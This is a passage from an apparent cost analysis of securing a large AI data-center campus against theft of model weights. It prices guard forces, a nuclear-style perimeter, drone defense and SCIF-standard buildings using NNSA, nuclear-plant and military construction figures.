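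Deducting the cost of ordinary commercial guards would change neither percentage by more than 0.05 points. Ten guards on duty at all times, at an assumed $40 per hour, would cost $3.5 million a year.

A new force also has a startup cost, which NNSA's budget doesn't include because its forces already exist. Hiring all the officers six months before the campus opens, to train them and process their paperwork, would cost a one-off $38 million for the lean force and $76 million for the heavy one. The larger sum is 0.2 percent of the campus's capital cost. An owner without access to a government firing range would also have to build or rent a range.

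### What commercial nuclear plants pay

Nuclear power plants are a useful comparison because private companies own them and employ armed guards under federal rules. Their costs are harder to find than NNSA's because regulators usually publish what a rule change would add or save rather than a plant's total spending.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission estimated the industry-wide cost of its last major overhaul of power-plant security, which took effect around 2009, at a one-off $115.7 million plus $38.7 million per year. Roughly 65 plant sites were operating at the time, so the average was about $1.8 million per site, plus $0.6 million per year. These sums exclude what plants were already spending on guards after the September 2001 attacks, so they are far below the full cost of a guard force. They do suggest that adding a new rule at an already well-guarded site costs little.

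*Security Regulations Pose Economic Challenge for SMRs*, from the American Action Forum, a think tank that studies the cost of regulation, gives a better price. It estimates that a small reactor would save about $273,000 a year for each armed responder it could do without. Existing rules require at least 10 armed responders at a nuclear plant.

It is unclear whether the $273,000 is the price of one employee or of one position that several employees fill in turn, and the difference is a factor of five. The figure works out to $131 per paid hour if it covers one employee, which is close to what NNSA spends. It works out to $31 per hour if it covers a position staffed all year, which is a more believable wage for a private guard. If the price is per position, 10 responders cost a plant $2.7 million a year, compared with $15 million at NNSA prices.

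Doubling the $31 hourly wage to cover benefits, training, weapons and supervision gives about $550,000 per post a year, roughly a third of NNSA's cost. At that price, the lean force costs $27 million a year and the heavy force $55 million, or 0.3 and 0.6 percent of the campus's annual cost.

*Risk-Informed Physical Security*, by the engineering company Enercon, gives a rougher figure for site security of "on the order of 20%" of a plant's operating budget. A 1-gigawatt reactor generates about 8 million megawatt-hours a year, and US plants spend about $20 per megawatt-hour on operations, excluding fuel and investment. Twenty percent of the resulting $160 million is around $32 million a year, within the range for the two forces at commercial prices. Enercon sells services that help plants reduce their security costs, so it has a reason to choose a high percentage.

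The same guard bill that is a fifth of a reactor's operating budget would be 0.4 percent of an AI campus's annual cost. Reactor developers therefore lobby over individual guards, but an AI company would have much less reason to fight over the size of its force. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been working on alternative rules since 2018 because current requirements "may not be appropriate" for small and advanced reactors, according to its *Regulatory Analysis for the Proposed Rule*.

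Commercial nuclear plants are probably a floor for state-level protection. They plan for a violent attack by a limited group, and their guards are there to prevent a release of radiation. They do not have to stop a foreign intelligence service that may spend years trying to copy a file.

### Which costs carry over to an AI campus

An AI campus has no uranium or plutonium to weigh and count, so the $65.0 million line for nuclear material control, only 5 percent of NNSA's security budget, does not apply. The closest equivalent is an inventory of chips, drives and encryption keys, which the owner would need anyway and which software can largely handle.

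Some of the guards' own work has no counterpart at an AI campus either. NNSA's officers train to recapture stolen nuclear material because losing even a small amount could be catastrophic. Recovering a stolen drive is less useful if the thief has already copied it. Guards at an AI campus would be more useful for delaying intruders long enough for staff to shut down the servers and erase the keys that decrypt the weights. A force with that aim might need fewer assault-trained officers, though it would still have to defend the power and cooling equipment against sabotage.

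On the other hand, technicians at a campus replace failed chips and drives every day, and someone must check each part on its way in and out. Few weapons plants have this work on the same scale. The escorts that the SL5 draft requires don't have to be armed officers, so they are better counted with the cost of vetting workers.

Two of NNSA's other budget lines, information security and program planning, also apply to a campus. Together they add $217.3 million to the $689.1 million for guards, raising the cost per officer from $313,000 to $412,000. Sensors and clearances are separate costs at a campus, so including them here would count them twice.

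| Basis for the price | Cost per post | 50 posts | 100 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial nuclear plant, wages doubled | $0.55 million | $27 million (0.3%) | $55 million (0.6%) |
| NNSA guards only | $1.5 million | $76 million (0.9%) | $152 million (1.8%) |
| NNSA guards, information security and planning | $2.0 million | $100 million (1.2%) | $200 million (2.4%) |
| All NNSA lines except nuclear material | $2.7 million | $137 million (1.6%) | $274 million (3.2%) |

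The third row gives the best estimate for the reference campus, $100 million to $200 million per year in fiscal 2027 dollars, which covers the guards and the staff who plan and check their work. It is probably a little high, because NNSA's planning budget also pays for running a national program. The last row is a cross-check on the combined total for guards, sensors and clearances.

An owner can cut posts by shrinking the area that needs them. NNSA paid for this at Y-12, where the $54 million construction item in 2025 funded the West End Protected Area Reduction Project. If only one of the campus's eight buildings held the protected weights, the other seven could keep the lean force's entrance guards and patrols. The heavy force would then need 21 fewer posts and cost $32 million less per year, counting guards only.

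### The 2012 break-in at Y-12

Spending on this scale does not guarantee protection. Before dawn on July 28, 2012, three untrained, unarmed peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at Y-12. They reached the outer wall of the building that stores the plant's highly enriched uranium, painted slogans on it and struck it with a hammer.

The Energy Department's inspector general reported a month later what went wrong. The sensors had detected the activists, but the site had so many false alarms that officers had learned to discount them. A camera that should have shown the intruders had been broken for months. Officers inside the building heard the hammering and thought it was maintenance work, and the first officer to arrive outside was slow to take control of the three intruders. The inspector general also criticized the site for relying too much on what the department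 calls compensatory measures, which often means posting an officer in place of broken equipment.

The failure was in maintenance, alertness and management. More officers might not have helped, since those on duty had the information they needed and did not act on it. A site has to buy guards and sensors together, because a cheap, noisy alarm system wastes the time of the officers who respond to it. The cost estimate also has to include testing, because a force that never meets a real attacker stays alert only if someone regularly stages mock attacks, and the officers who take part are away from their posts.

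NNSA was also trying to stop a somewhat different adversary from the one in the SL5 draft. The Department of Energy describes threats to its sites ranging from minor incidents to acts of terrorism. Guards defend well against a small armed team and make it harder for an agent to enter a building unseen, but they can do little about a missile or an employee with legitimate access. A state would probably try to get around the guards before fighting them.

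The heavy force's 487 officers would almost double the campus's permanent workforce, and a foreign intelligence service might recruit any of them. NNSA screens people in the most sensitive jobs through its Human Reliability Program, which includes medical and psychological checks. A campus would need something similar, so adding guards would also raise the cost of vetting.

### Whether a private owner could arm such a force

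Hiring the officers is legally simple. NNSA's guards already work for contractors, and power companies employ guards or hire them from security firms. Finding enough officers may be harder. One heavy force would be 22 percent the size of NNSA's, and ten campuses would need more than twice as many officers as NNSA has. NNSA expects to pay its officers higher labor rates in 2027, and it offers bonuses to recruit and keep its convoy agents. If several AI companies recruited from the same group of former soldiers and police officers at once, $313,000 per officer could be too low.

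Weapons are the larger difficulty. State laws in the United States set the licensing rules for armed private guards and sometimes limit the type of weapon they can carry. Federal law also bars private owners from acquiring machine guns made after May 1986. A campus could legally equip its guards with pistols, shotguns, body armor and, in most states, semi-automatic rifles, but not with the heavier weapons available to NNSA's forces.

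Nuclear sites have special legal exemptions that have no equivalent for data centers. The Atomic Energy Act allows the Energy Department to authorize its contractors' guards to carry firearms and make arrests. Since 2005, the act has also let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission permit guards at the facilities it licenses to carry weapons that state or local law would otherwise forbid, including machine guns in some cases. One of the commission's cost analyses has a separate category for the cost to plants of adopting this power, called preemption authority.

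Rules on when guards may shoot also differ. Federal regulations let Energy Department officers use deadly force to stop the theft of a nuclear weapon or of material that could be made into one. State laws generally let a private guard shoot to protect a life, but most don't allow it merely to protect property. A thief who takes a drive of model weights from a data center is legally stealing property, even if the model is worth billions of dollars. The guards could block the exit, try to detain the thief and call the police, but their weapons would be of limited use unless the thief threatened someone.

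These limits reduce what the guards can do more than they change what the guards cost. An owner could partly compensate with stronger doors and more officers, and doubling the 32 responders in the heavy force would add only $49 million a year in guard costs. Getting the legal powers of a nuclear site would take an act of Congress, or possibly a campus on federal land where government officers already patrol. The federal land option makes RAND's ranking of Pantex as a promising data center location more relevant. However, NNSA pays the guards there to protect warheads, and the force would need extra officers, and presumably a customer to pay for them, before it could also protect a gigawatt of servers.

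## Pricing the perimeter, sensors and drone defense

A perimeter like those around US nuclear weapons sites would cost the reference campus about $600 million to build, or 1.6 percent of its capital cost. Drone defense would add roughly $100 million. The perimeter figure could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, because NNSA has rebuilt few perimeters recently and each project's budget covered much more than a fence.

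### What a nuclear-grade perimeter does

The Energy Department calls this kind of boundary a perimeter intrusion detection and assessment system, or PIDAS. It consists of two parallel fences, a cleared strip between them, and equipment to monitor the strip.

| Part | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Outer fence | Keeps animals and passers-by out of the strip, so an alarm is more likely to mean an intruder |
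| Cleared strip | Gives sensors and cameras a clear view, with nothing to hide behind |
| Sensors, such as buried cables and microwave beams | Detect someone crossing the strip |
| Cameras and lights | Show guards what set off the alarm |
| Inner fence | Adds a little delay after the alarm |
| Vehicle barriers | Stop a truck from driving through both fences |
| Controlled entrances | Check identities and search people and vehicles |
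| Patrol road | Lets guards reach any point quickly |

Fences alone provide little delay, since a person with bolt cutters can get through chain link in well under a minute. Guards can stop an intruder only if the barriers remaining after the first alarm take longer to get through than the guards take to respond. The SL5 draft allows guards up to 5 minutes to respond, so the inner fence, the open ground and the building's walls must together hold an intruder for longer than that after the alarm.

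Most sites use more than one type of sensor. If two sensors each detect 90 percent of intruders and fail independently, 1 percent of intruders get past both. In practice, failures are often not independent, because fog, snow or a damaged cable can affect several sensors at once.

Each sensor also produces false alarms. Engineers usually divide a perimeter into sectors of about 100 meters, short enough for one camera to cover, so a 5-mile boundary has about 80 sectors. With three false alarms per sector per day, the alarm station would receive one every 6 minutes. At that rate guards may start to discount them, as they did at Y-12 before the 2012 break-in.

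### The new fence line at Y-12

Y-12's high-security zone used to include old buildings that no longer needed such strong protection. The West End Protected Area Reduction project moved the western boundary inward, which cut the zone by about 70 acres, or nearly half. According to NNSA (2026), the project built an entrance facility and six new perimeter sectors, renovated three existing sectors and upgraded several other buildings.

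The project cost $260 million, according to Y-12 National Security Complex's *Major construction concludes on West End Protected Area Reduction Project at Y-12*. The $54 million in NNSA's fiscal 2025 budget was one year's share of that sum. Work began in April 2021, and NNSA announced completion in June 2026.

The project was originally budgeted at $160 million and due for completion in July 2025. NNSA raised the budget to $265 million in 2024. GAO's *Nuclear Security Enterprise* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, attributes the increase to late utility projects that delayed access to the site, a subcontractor's default, and major design changes forced by poor planning and unexpected ground conditions. Workers later found mercury in the soil, and a burst water main washed away some of the site preparation. NNSA had pushed the completion date back to April 2028, but the project finished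 22 months before that, 11 months later than originally planned.

The length of the new fence has to be inferred. NNSA's *NEPA 4834, rev 3, West End Protected Area Reduction (WEPAR) Project*, an environmental review form, says that the project would remove about 1 mile of old perimeter. Suppose that the old fence ran around three sides of a rectangle of depth d and width w, and that the new fence closes the fourth side:

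2d + w = 1 mile

d × w = 70 acres = 0.109 square miles

The solutions for w are 0.32 and 0.68 miles. Six new 100-meter sectors would total 0.37 miles, close to the shorter solution, so the new line is probably about a third of a mile long. It took five years to build.

### The Los Alamos upgrade

Los Alamos National Laboratory replaced the perimeter around Technical Area 55, its plutonium complex, between 2009 and 2014. According to *New security system finally complete at Los Alamos* (2014), the final cost was $244 million. The project finished about 15 months after its planned completion date of January 2013.

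Whether the project went over budget depends on the starting figure. DOE Office of Inspector General's *NNSA's Management of the $245 Million Nuclear Materials Safeguards and Security Upgrades* (2014) reports that NNSA cut the budget from $245 million to $213 million after low bids, then raised it to $254 million. The laboratory's contractor agreed to pay $10 million of that, and NNSA argued that the remaining $244 million was just under the original budget. The inspector general counted a $41 million overrun because the government was getting only the work promised for $213 million. This comparison is more useful for estimating costs because it holds the scope of the work constant.

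Ground conditions were a major cause here too. The design for the northern fence relied on a 2007 survey, but the soil had since eroded. The laboratory added a retaining wall, then found a radioactive waste pipe in the path of that wall's foundations and needed another wall. The change cost $11.7 million. Of that, $8.9 million came from its effects on other contracts, including $4.2 million for extra security.

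A wiring mistake did more damage. Alarm cables must follow separate routes so that one cut cannot disable the whole system, but a contractor put cables from different systems in the same duct. The laboratory found and fixed the error in one section in 2011 but did not check the next. Tests in September 2012 showed the full extent of the problem, and work stopped soon after.

The sensors also needed changes. *Security project close to completion* (2014), a local news report, says that morning glare blinded cameras and that buried sensors interfered with one another because they were too close together. The laboratory changed the cameras and lenses and used microwave sensors on some stretches.

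### Cost per mile

Both totals include entrances, control equipment and utilities, so dividing them by fence length gives a very high cost per mile. Contract notices are a better guide to the cost of the fence line itself. SAM Daily's *South Perimeter Intrusion, Detection, Assessment, and Delay System (PIDADS)* (2009), a federal contract notice, gives a figure of about $22 million for the southern section at Los Alamos, including civil works, sensors and barriers.

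For Y-12, SAM Daily's *West End Protected Area Reduction (WEPAR) Perimeter Intrusion Detection and Assessment System* (2020) requires bidders to be able to obtain bonds for at least $24 million and to bond their entire bid. The planners therefore probably expected a price of no more than about $24 million, though the notice doesn't give one. The work included grading, a retaining wall, a patrol road, a cable trench, vehicle barriers and power.

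Technical Area 55 covers roughly 40 acres, and a square of that size has a 1-mile perimeter. The table assumes that the southern section was half of that perimeter and that construction prices have risen 60 percent since the Los Alamos work and 35 percent since 2020.

| Basis | Cost | Assumed length | Cost per mile | In 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos, whole project | $244 million | 1 mile | $244 million | $390 million |
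| Los Alamos, southern section | $22 million | 0.5 miles | $44 million | $70 million |
| Y-12, whole project | $260 million | 0.37 miles | $700 million | About $700 million |
| Y-12, fence contract | Up to $24 million | 0.37 miles | Up to $65 million | Up to $88 million |

The estimate for the reference campus is $100 million per mile. This is higher than both contract figures because they predate construction, and the two projects went over budget by 19 and 62 percent. It is probably too high for a new campus on clean, level ground, where contractors don't have to work around buried waste or keep a plutonium site secure during construction. The US border wall built between 2017 and 2021 cost roughly $20 million per mile, including roads, lights and cameras in many places. It has no double line of sensors, so $20 million is a reasonable floor.

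Entrances are priced separately because they depend on how many people pass through, and a longer fence doesn't necessarily need more of them. GAO lists a planned entrance facility for 800 additional workers at Los Alamos's Technical Area 55 with a budget of $209 million, so two would cost $418 million. The estimate here is $50 million each for two entrances and their control rooms, about a quarter of the Los Alamos price. This assumes that a commercial builder on empty land would avoid most of the cost of working at an active nuclear site.

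### Pricing the campus boundary

The perimeter of a square grows with the square root of its area. With area A in acres, its length in miles is:

P = 4 × √(A / 640)

The reference campus's 1,000 acres therefore need 5 miles of fence, and 4,000 acres would need 10 miles. A campus with four times the land and four times the computing power would spend twice as much on its fence, so the fence's share of capital cost would halve.

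The same rule limits the savings from fencing a smaller area. The eight data halls have 4 million square feet of floor area, which is 92 acres if they are all single-story. With roads, cooling and electrical equipment, they might fit into 250 acres, a quarter of the site. Enclosing that area would still take half as much fence as enclosing the whole site.

| Area inside the perimeter | Length | Fence line | Entrances | Total | Share of capital cost |
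|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole site, 1,000 acres | 5 miles | $500 million | $100 million | $600 million | 1.6% |
| All eight data halls, 250 acres | 2.5 miles | $250 million | $100 million | $350 million | 0.9% |
| One data hall, 31 acres | 0.9 miles | $88 million | $50 million | $138 million | 0.4% |

Fencing each hall separately would be a poor choice because eight enclosures of 31 acres each need 7.1 miles of fence, which is longer than the boundary of the entire site.

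A tighter line also gives guards less warning. About 0.3 miles of open ground separates the outer boundary from a 250-acre square in the middle of the site. An intruder running at 6 miles per hour needs 3 minutes to cross it, more than half of the guards' 5-minute response time. A vehicle at 40 miles per hour crosses it in less than 30 seconds. The better arrangement is probably a nuclear-grade line around the halls, with an ordinary fence, cameras and vehicle barriers at the property line. Most of that outer fence belongs in the commercial security baseline, because the owner would build one anyway.

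Any substation or gas turbine outside the inner line would be easier to sabotage. An owner worried only about stolen weights could accept that risk, but one worried about a shutdown would need to extend the line or protect the equipment separately. The $600 million estimate for the whole site covers both cases.

At $20 million per mile, the whole-site perimeter would cost $200 million, including entrances. At the full Los Alamos project cost of $390 million per mile, it would cost $1.95 billion, or 5.1 percent of capital cost, but this assumes that the number of entrances and control rooms grows in proportion to the perimeter's length. The perimeter would have to cost about $360 million per mile to reach the 5 percent threshold.

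Spread over the life of the assets, the $600 million comes to $78 million a year, or 0.9 percent of the campus's annual cost. If everything wore out as fast as servers, the annual cost would be $144 million, or 1.7 percent. Sensors need regular replacement. Potomac Officers Club, a networking organization for government contractors, describes a separate $100 million security refurbishment program that NNSA planned to complete by late 2025.

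NNSA's request for physical security systems averages $31 million a year for each of its eight main sites. That is 0.4 percent of the campus's annual cost and a reasonable allowance for maintenance and testing. This allowance overlaps somewhat with the yearly capital charge, because NNSA also uses the money to replace old equipment and buy drone defenses.

The schedule may be a bigger problem than the price. The perimeter projects at Los Alamos and Y-12 each took about five years, while the developers of the Abilene campus planned to finish all eight buildings in about two and a half years. Building a perimeter at a new site should take less time, particularly if the owner surveys the ground first and completes the perimeter before the chips arrive. In 1976, planners of a 2-mile nuclear perimeter on flat land in the southern Great Plains allowed one year for design and installation.

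### The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers

A fence does not stop an attack from the air. In 2026, Iran sent drones against American data centers in the Gulf the day after the United States and Israel began their strikes on Iran. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain were still offline months later.

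In September, Amazon was unable to restore its damaged Bahrain facility or one of its data zones in the Emirates, and customers had to move their work to other regions (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). Some customers lost data permanently, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026).

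Drones may not have caused all of the lasting damage. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main Bahrain site with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). An owner's security budget can plausibly cover defenses against small drones, but stopping cruise missiles takes military air defenses.

The strikes show that a state will attack data centers in wartime and that repairs can take many months. They are weaker evidence about the risk in Texas or Ohio, which are thousands of miles from Iranian launch sites. A closer precedent for an American campus is Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian air bases. Ukrainian agents smuggled more than 100 small drones deep into Russia in trucks and launched them near their targets. Border defenses do little against that kind of attack, so a campus needs its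 own way to detect drones.

### What drone defense costs

NNSA's budget doesn't list drone defense separately, so the cost at any one site is unclear. The Department of Energy says its 2027 purchases will update existing systems and add new equipment, which NNSA is testing with Idaho National Laboratory. NNSA also plans to link this equipment to Caerus, the security system that will replace the aging one at sites with the most dangerous nuclear material.

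The department's Counter Uncrewed Vehicle Platform, which would protect convoys carrying nuclear weapons, would cost $109 million in total, with annual spending rising from $10 million in 2027 to nearly $39 million in 2030. The budget doesn't specify the number of vehicles, so the total supports only a rough order-of-magnitude estimate.

In 2022, the US government approved selling Qatar ten fixed-site counter-drone systems and 200 interceptors for an estimated $1 billion. That averages $100 million per system, including interceptors, training and support. The campus is only 1.25 miles across, so one system could probably cover it.

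The estimate for drone defense at the reference campus is therefore $100 million, or 0.3 percent of capital cost. Because electronics age quickly, the yearly charge is $24 million, also 0.3 percent of annual cost. A backup system would double both costs. The Qatari sale included 20 interceptors per system, so a swarm of 100 drones could exhaust them. Another 100 interceptors at roughly $100,000 each would add $10 million.

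Strengthening the buildings is an alternative that still works when the interceptors run out. Each $100 per square foot of roof strengthening would add $400 million, or 1.1 percent of capital cost, if the halls are single-story. The Emirates are considering putting data centers underground, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. For an American campus, nets, screens around transformers and spare cooling equipment are probably better value than burying the servers.

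An owner who fears only the theft of weights could leave out the interceptors but should still want detection, because a drone can photograph the site or carry a radio receiver close to the buildings.

### Who may stop a drone in the United States

A private owner can buy radars and cameras to watch for drones but generally can't lawfully bring one down. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, and destroying an aircraft is a crime. Communications law prohibits private jamming. Using detection equipment that intercepts the signals between a drone and its operator may also violate wiretapping laws. Four federal agencies warned private buyers about these limits in 2020.

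Congress has exempted a few agencies. The Defense and Energy departments can disable drones that threaten certain military and nuclear sites, and the Justice and Homeland Security departments can do so in other specified cases. A law passed in December 2025 extended similar powers to trained state and local police, but not to private security guards.

A campus owner could pay for a $100 million system, but a government agency or authorized police force would have to operate the part that stops drones. Without an agreement with one of them, the owner's practical options are to detect drones, strengthen buildings and call the authorities. A small drone launched from a nearby road can arrive in about a minute, so police who are not already on site would usually be too late.

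### Where national air defense begins

Defense costs can sensibly be divided according to where an attack starts. The campus budget should cover defense against small drones launched nearby, because they arrive too quickly for anyone farther away to respond. Missiles and long-range drones that cross a national border are the military's responsibility. The radars, aircraft and interceptors that stop them protect the whole region and would be needed even without the campus.

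Nuclear power plants already follow this principle. Federal rules do not require their owners to design against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government, and the federal government is responsible for defending against those attacks.

One objection is that a very valuable campus could become a reason to deploy air defenses. If the military placed a Patriot battery there solely to protect the servers, charging the owner would be fairer. A new battery with its missiles costs about $1.1 billion, or 2.9 percent of the campus's capital cost, excluding crew pay. Adding that to the $600 million perimeter and $100 million of drone defense would bring the total to $1.8 billion, just below the 5 percent threshold.

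The case for leaving air defense out is weaker in the Gulf. Iranian drones hit Amazon's facilities in the Emirates even though the country had modern missile defenses. An owner building there has to include the remaining risk in the cost of the location, whether by paying for stronger buildings, insurance or a second campus elsewhere.

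## Pricing buildings made to the standard for classified rooms

Building all eight data halls to the standard for classified rooms would cost the reference campus about $3 billion, or 8 percent of its capital cost. That is several times the cost of the perimeter and drone defense combined, and it is the first item to pass the 5 percent threshold on its own. The estimate is also less certain than the estimates for those defenses, because no public price exists for a shielded hall that draws 125 megawatts. Enclosing only the server rooms inside the halls would cost about $1.1 billion.

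### The Army's cost model

The most useful public tool is a worksheet in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012). Military planners used it to estimate how much a SCIF would add to the cost of a building before anyone had designed it. The planner picks one option in each of five categories. Every option has a factor for construction and another for "security administration", which is mostly the labor of watching and documenting the work. The planner adds up the factors and multiplies them by the cost of an ordinary military office:

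Added cost = SCIF area × office cost per square foot × (construction factors + security factors)

These are the options for a site in the United States. The model has higher location and labor factors for sites abroad.

| Category | Option | Construction | Security administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to 5,000 sq ft | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Size | 5,000 to 50,000 sq ft | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Size | 50,000 sq ft or more | 0.30 | 0.20 |
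| Risk | Low or medium technical threat | 0 | 0.50 |
| Risk | High threat, building hard to attack | 0 | 0.70 |
| Risk | Critical or high threat, or vulnerable building | 0 | 0.90 |
| Emissions | Soundproofing only | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Emissions | TEMPEST shielding | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Location | United States | 0 | 0 |
| Labor | United States | 0.10 | 0 |

A higher risk rating requires more observers but doesn't change the construction cost. The Corps sets the observation level at 9 percent for the lowest risk category, 12.5 percent for the middle and 25 percent for the highest.

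The Corps' American example is a brigade headquarters of 43,400 square feet that contains a 7,500-square-foot SCIF. The threat is low or medium and the room needs no shielding, so the factors add up to 0.80 for construction and 0.90 for security administration. At the office baseline of $252.40 per square foot, the SCIF costs an extra $202 per square foot for construction and $227 for security labor, or $3.2 million in total. The headquarters would cost $7.0 million without these additions, so securing about a sixth of the floor raises the price by 46 percent.

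A data hall falls into the largest size class. The factors then add up as follows:

| Threat | Soundproofing only | TEMPEST shielding |
|---|---|---|
| Low or medium | 0.70 + 0.80 = 1.50 | 1.40 + 0.90 = 2.30 |
| Highest | 0.70 + 1.20 = 1.90 | 1.40 + 1.30 = 2.70 |

Building to the standard for classified rooms adds between 1.5 and 2.7 times the price of an office with the same floor area. The model's largest size class starts at 50,000 square feet, and each of the campus's halls covers 500,000, so the model may not account for some savings from scale.

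### Bringing the prices up to 2026

The $252.40 baseline is too high for a large building. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Appendix A, Part I and II (Building and Support Facilities)* (2012), a price list from the same year, gives $201 per square foot for a standard office of 65,000 square feet, in October 2014 prices. The $252.40 is probably the same price adjusted for a small building, because small buildings cost more per square foot. For very large buildings, the Department of Defense's *Programming Cost Estimates for Military Construction* (2026) multiplies the standard price by 0.92, which gives $185 per square foot.

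The model expired in October 2014, and there is no obvious public successor. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Roles and Responsibilities for Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF) Planning and Design* (2015) lets projects pay for construction security out of construction funds but doesn't update the model's factors. The text of the Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) has no SCIF factors, and its unit costs exclude intrusion alarm installation, electronic security wiring, and cybersecurity.

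One way to update the baseline is to apply the Turner Building Cost Index, a large American contractor's measure of nonresidential building prices. The index rose by roughly 65 percent between 2014 and 2026, which raises the baseline from $185 to $305.

The other way is to use a current office price, as the Corps intended for the model. A worked example in the Department of Defense's estimating guide prices a 45,000-square-foot office at $503 per square foot, or $463 after adjusting for size. The guide warns that the figure may not be current. It also treats the price as dating from October 2021, which would make it about 11 percent higher by October 2026.

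| Office price | Baseline for a large building | 4 million sq ft at 1.5 | 4 million sq ft at 2.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 list, October 2014 prices | $185 per sq ft | $1.1 billion | $2.0 billion |
| 2012 list, raised by the Turner index | $305 per sq ft | $1.8 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Department of Defense's 2026 example | $463 per sq ft | $2.8 billion | $5.0 billion |

The last row equals 7.3 to 13.2 percent of the campus's capital cost, compared with 4.8 to 8.7 percent for the row above. Military office prices seem to have risen much faster than construction prices in general. Newer building requirements may explain some of that, and they wouldn't necessarily make a SCIF's walls more expensive. The $463 baseline is therefore probably too high, but the estimates below use it because it is the cautious choice.

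Official inflation forecasts can also mislead. The worked example uses a projection that military construction prices would rise 10.6 percent in the five years to October 2026. The Department of Energy's *DOE Model Cost Comparison* shows the modeled cost of a telephone center rising 19 percent between 2022 and 2026, and that of a bunker rising 13 percent.

### Market prices and finished buildings

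Commercial prices are in the same range. Area Development's *Navigating the new era of SCIF construction* (2025) puts the average cost at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges*, a commercial property press article, says construction frequently costs more than $500 per square foot.

At these prices, 4 million square feet would cost between $1.4 billion and $4.0 billion, or $2.0 billion at $500 per square foot. It is unclear how much of a building the prices cover. Many SCIFs are rooms inside existing offices, so the prices probably include lighting, carpets and air conditioning but leave out the structure. A data hall needs few of those finishes, but it needs far larger openings for power and cooling than an office does, and the $350 to $1,000 range dates from around the time that stricter shielding rules came in.

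*SAS Standard Design Program Areas* lists the Army's price for a division or corps headquarters, which normally contains SCIF space, at $487 per square foot for 143,000 square feet. The price assumes a construction midpoint of October 2023. It is only 5 percent above the $463 office baseline, but the Corps usually prices the extra SCIF measures on a separate line, so the $487 may not include them.

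Two finished headquarters of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite images, give a rough check on the total. Its 2.3-million-square-foot building in Springfield, Virginia, opened in 2011 and cost about $1.8 billion. That is about $780 per square foot, or around $1,300 in 2026 prices. The agency's new St. Louis campus cost about $1.7 billion, or roughly $2,400 per square foot of its main office building, but that figure includes parking garages, entrances and other site works.

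With the $463 baseline, the Corps' model implies a price of $1,160 to $1,710 per square foot, including the ordinary building. The Virginia headquarters falls within that range, and the St. Louis campus is well above it. Both are offices where thousands of people handle secrets, so they are weak evidence of what a server hall would cost.

### The 2025 rules on radio shielding

In March 2025, the government published its largest revision of the SCIF rules (ICD 705) in 15 years. According to *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), a legal briefing for landlords and contractors, the older rules focused on sound and physical entry. The revised rules also require radio shielding in the walls, ceilings and doors.

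The revision also adds TEMPEST measures, which Stolley and colleagues list as conductive enclosures, shielded cables, fiber optics, power-line filters and honeycomb steel panels on all sides. They expect many existing SCIFs, perhaps most, to need a complete rebuild, which can be cheaper than a retrofit. This is a strong reason to decide on shielding for a new campus before the foundations are laid.

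Neither the government nor the industry seems to have published the cost of complying, although Bisnow calls the shielding foils an expensive upgrade. An earlier change in the rules gives a rough lower figure. Phillippe and Cooper's *SCIF Construction* cites an industry study that found SCIFs cost 24.2 percent more on average under the original ICD 705 than under the rules it replaced. That revision mostly specified stronger walls, more security staff and higher clearances. A similar increase on a room that costs $500 per square foot would add $121 per square foot, or about $480 million across the campus.

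The Corps' model gives a higher figure. Choosing TEMPEST shielding over soundproofing adds 0.70 to the construction factors. This adds $324 per square foot, or $1.3 billion across the campus. Meeting the 2025 revision probably costs less where foil is enough, and more where an inspector requires welded steel.

If shielding is now standard, the model's unshielded cases no longer apply to a new SCIF. The lowest result for the campus would then be 2.3 times the office baseline, or $4.3 billion. The shielded cases would apply anyway to an owner following the SL5 draft, because it requires radio shielding.

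The revised rules also affect plumbing, and Bisnow reports that designers are moving bathrooms and kitchens out of secure areas as a result. That works in an office, but a liquid-cooled server hall needs large water pipes inside.

### Why the base matters so much

The factors apply to the cost of an office. Applying them by mistake to the campus's $12 billion of construction, land and utility works would put the cost of protection at $18 billion to $32 billion. Using Epoch AI's 2025 figure of $14 billion for everything except computing equipment would raise that to $21 billion to $38 billion. The top of the second range equals the price of the entire reference campus, including its chips.

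These results are far too high because most of the $12 billion pays for power and cooling. Over 4 million square feet, the $12 billion is $3,000 per square foot, more than six times the office baseline. Thicker walls don't make generators and chillers 2.7 times more expensive. The Corps' 2012 price list shows the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a large warehouse at $122 per square foot, an office at $201 and a data-processing center at $328.

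The office baseline isn't ideal either. Walls, shielding and supervision each depend on something different, so it is better to estimate them separately.

The cost of walls depends on their area, which grows more slowly than floor area. A square room of 7,500 square feet with 12-foot walls has 0.55 square feet of wall per square foot of floor, while a square hall of 500,000 square feet with 30-foot walls has 0.17. The eight halls have about 680,000 square feet of outer wall, so an extra $100 per square foot for stronger, soundproof construction would cost $68 million. Strengthening and sealing the roofs at $50 per square foot would add $200 million. Both unit prices are assumptions, but they would have to be almost five times higher for the total to reach the $1.3 billion estimated with the Corps' model for unshielded construction.

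The fences and guards already in the estimate may make stronger walls unnecessary. The Department of Defense's *SCIF/SAPF Planning, Design, and Construction* (2023) counts a fenced compound with controlled gates as "security in depth", meaning layers of protection outside the room. The official who accredits a SCIF considers those layers when deciding whether the walls need more than the minimum.

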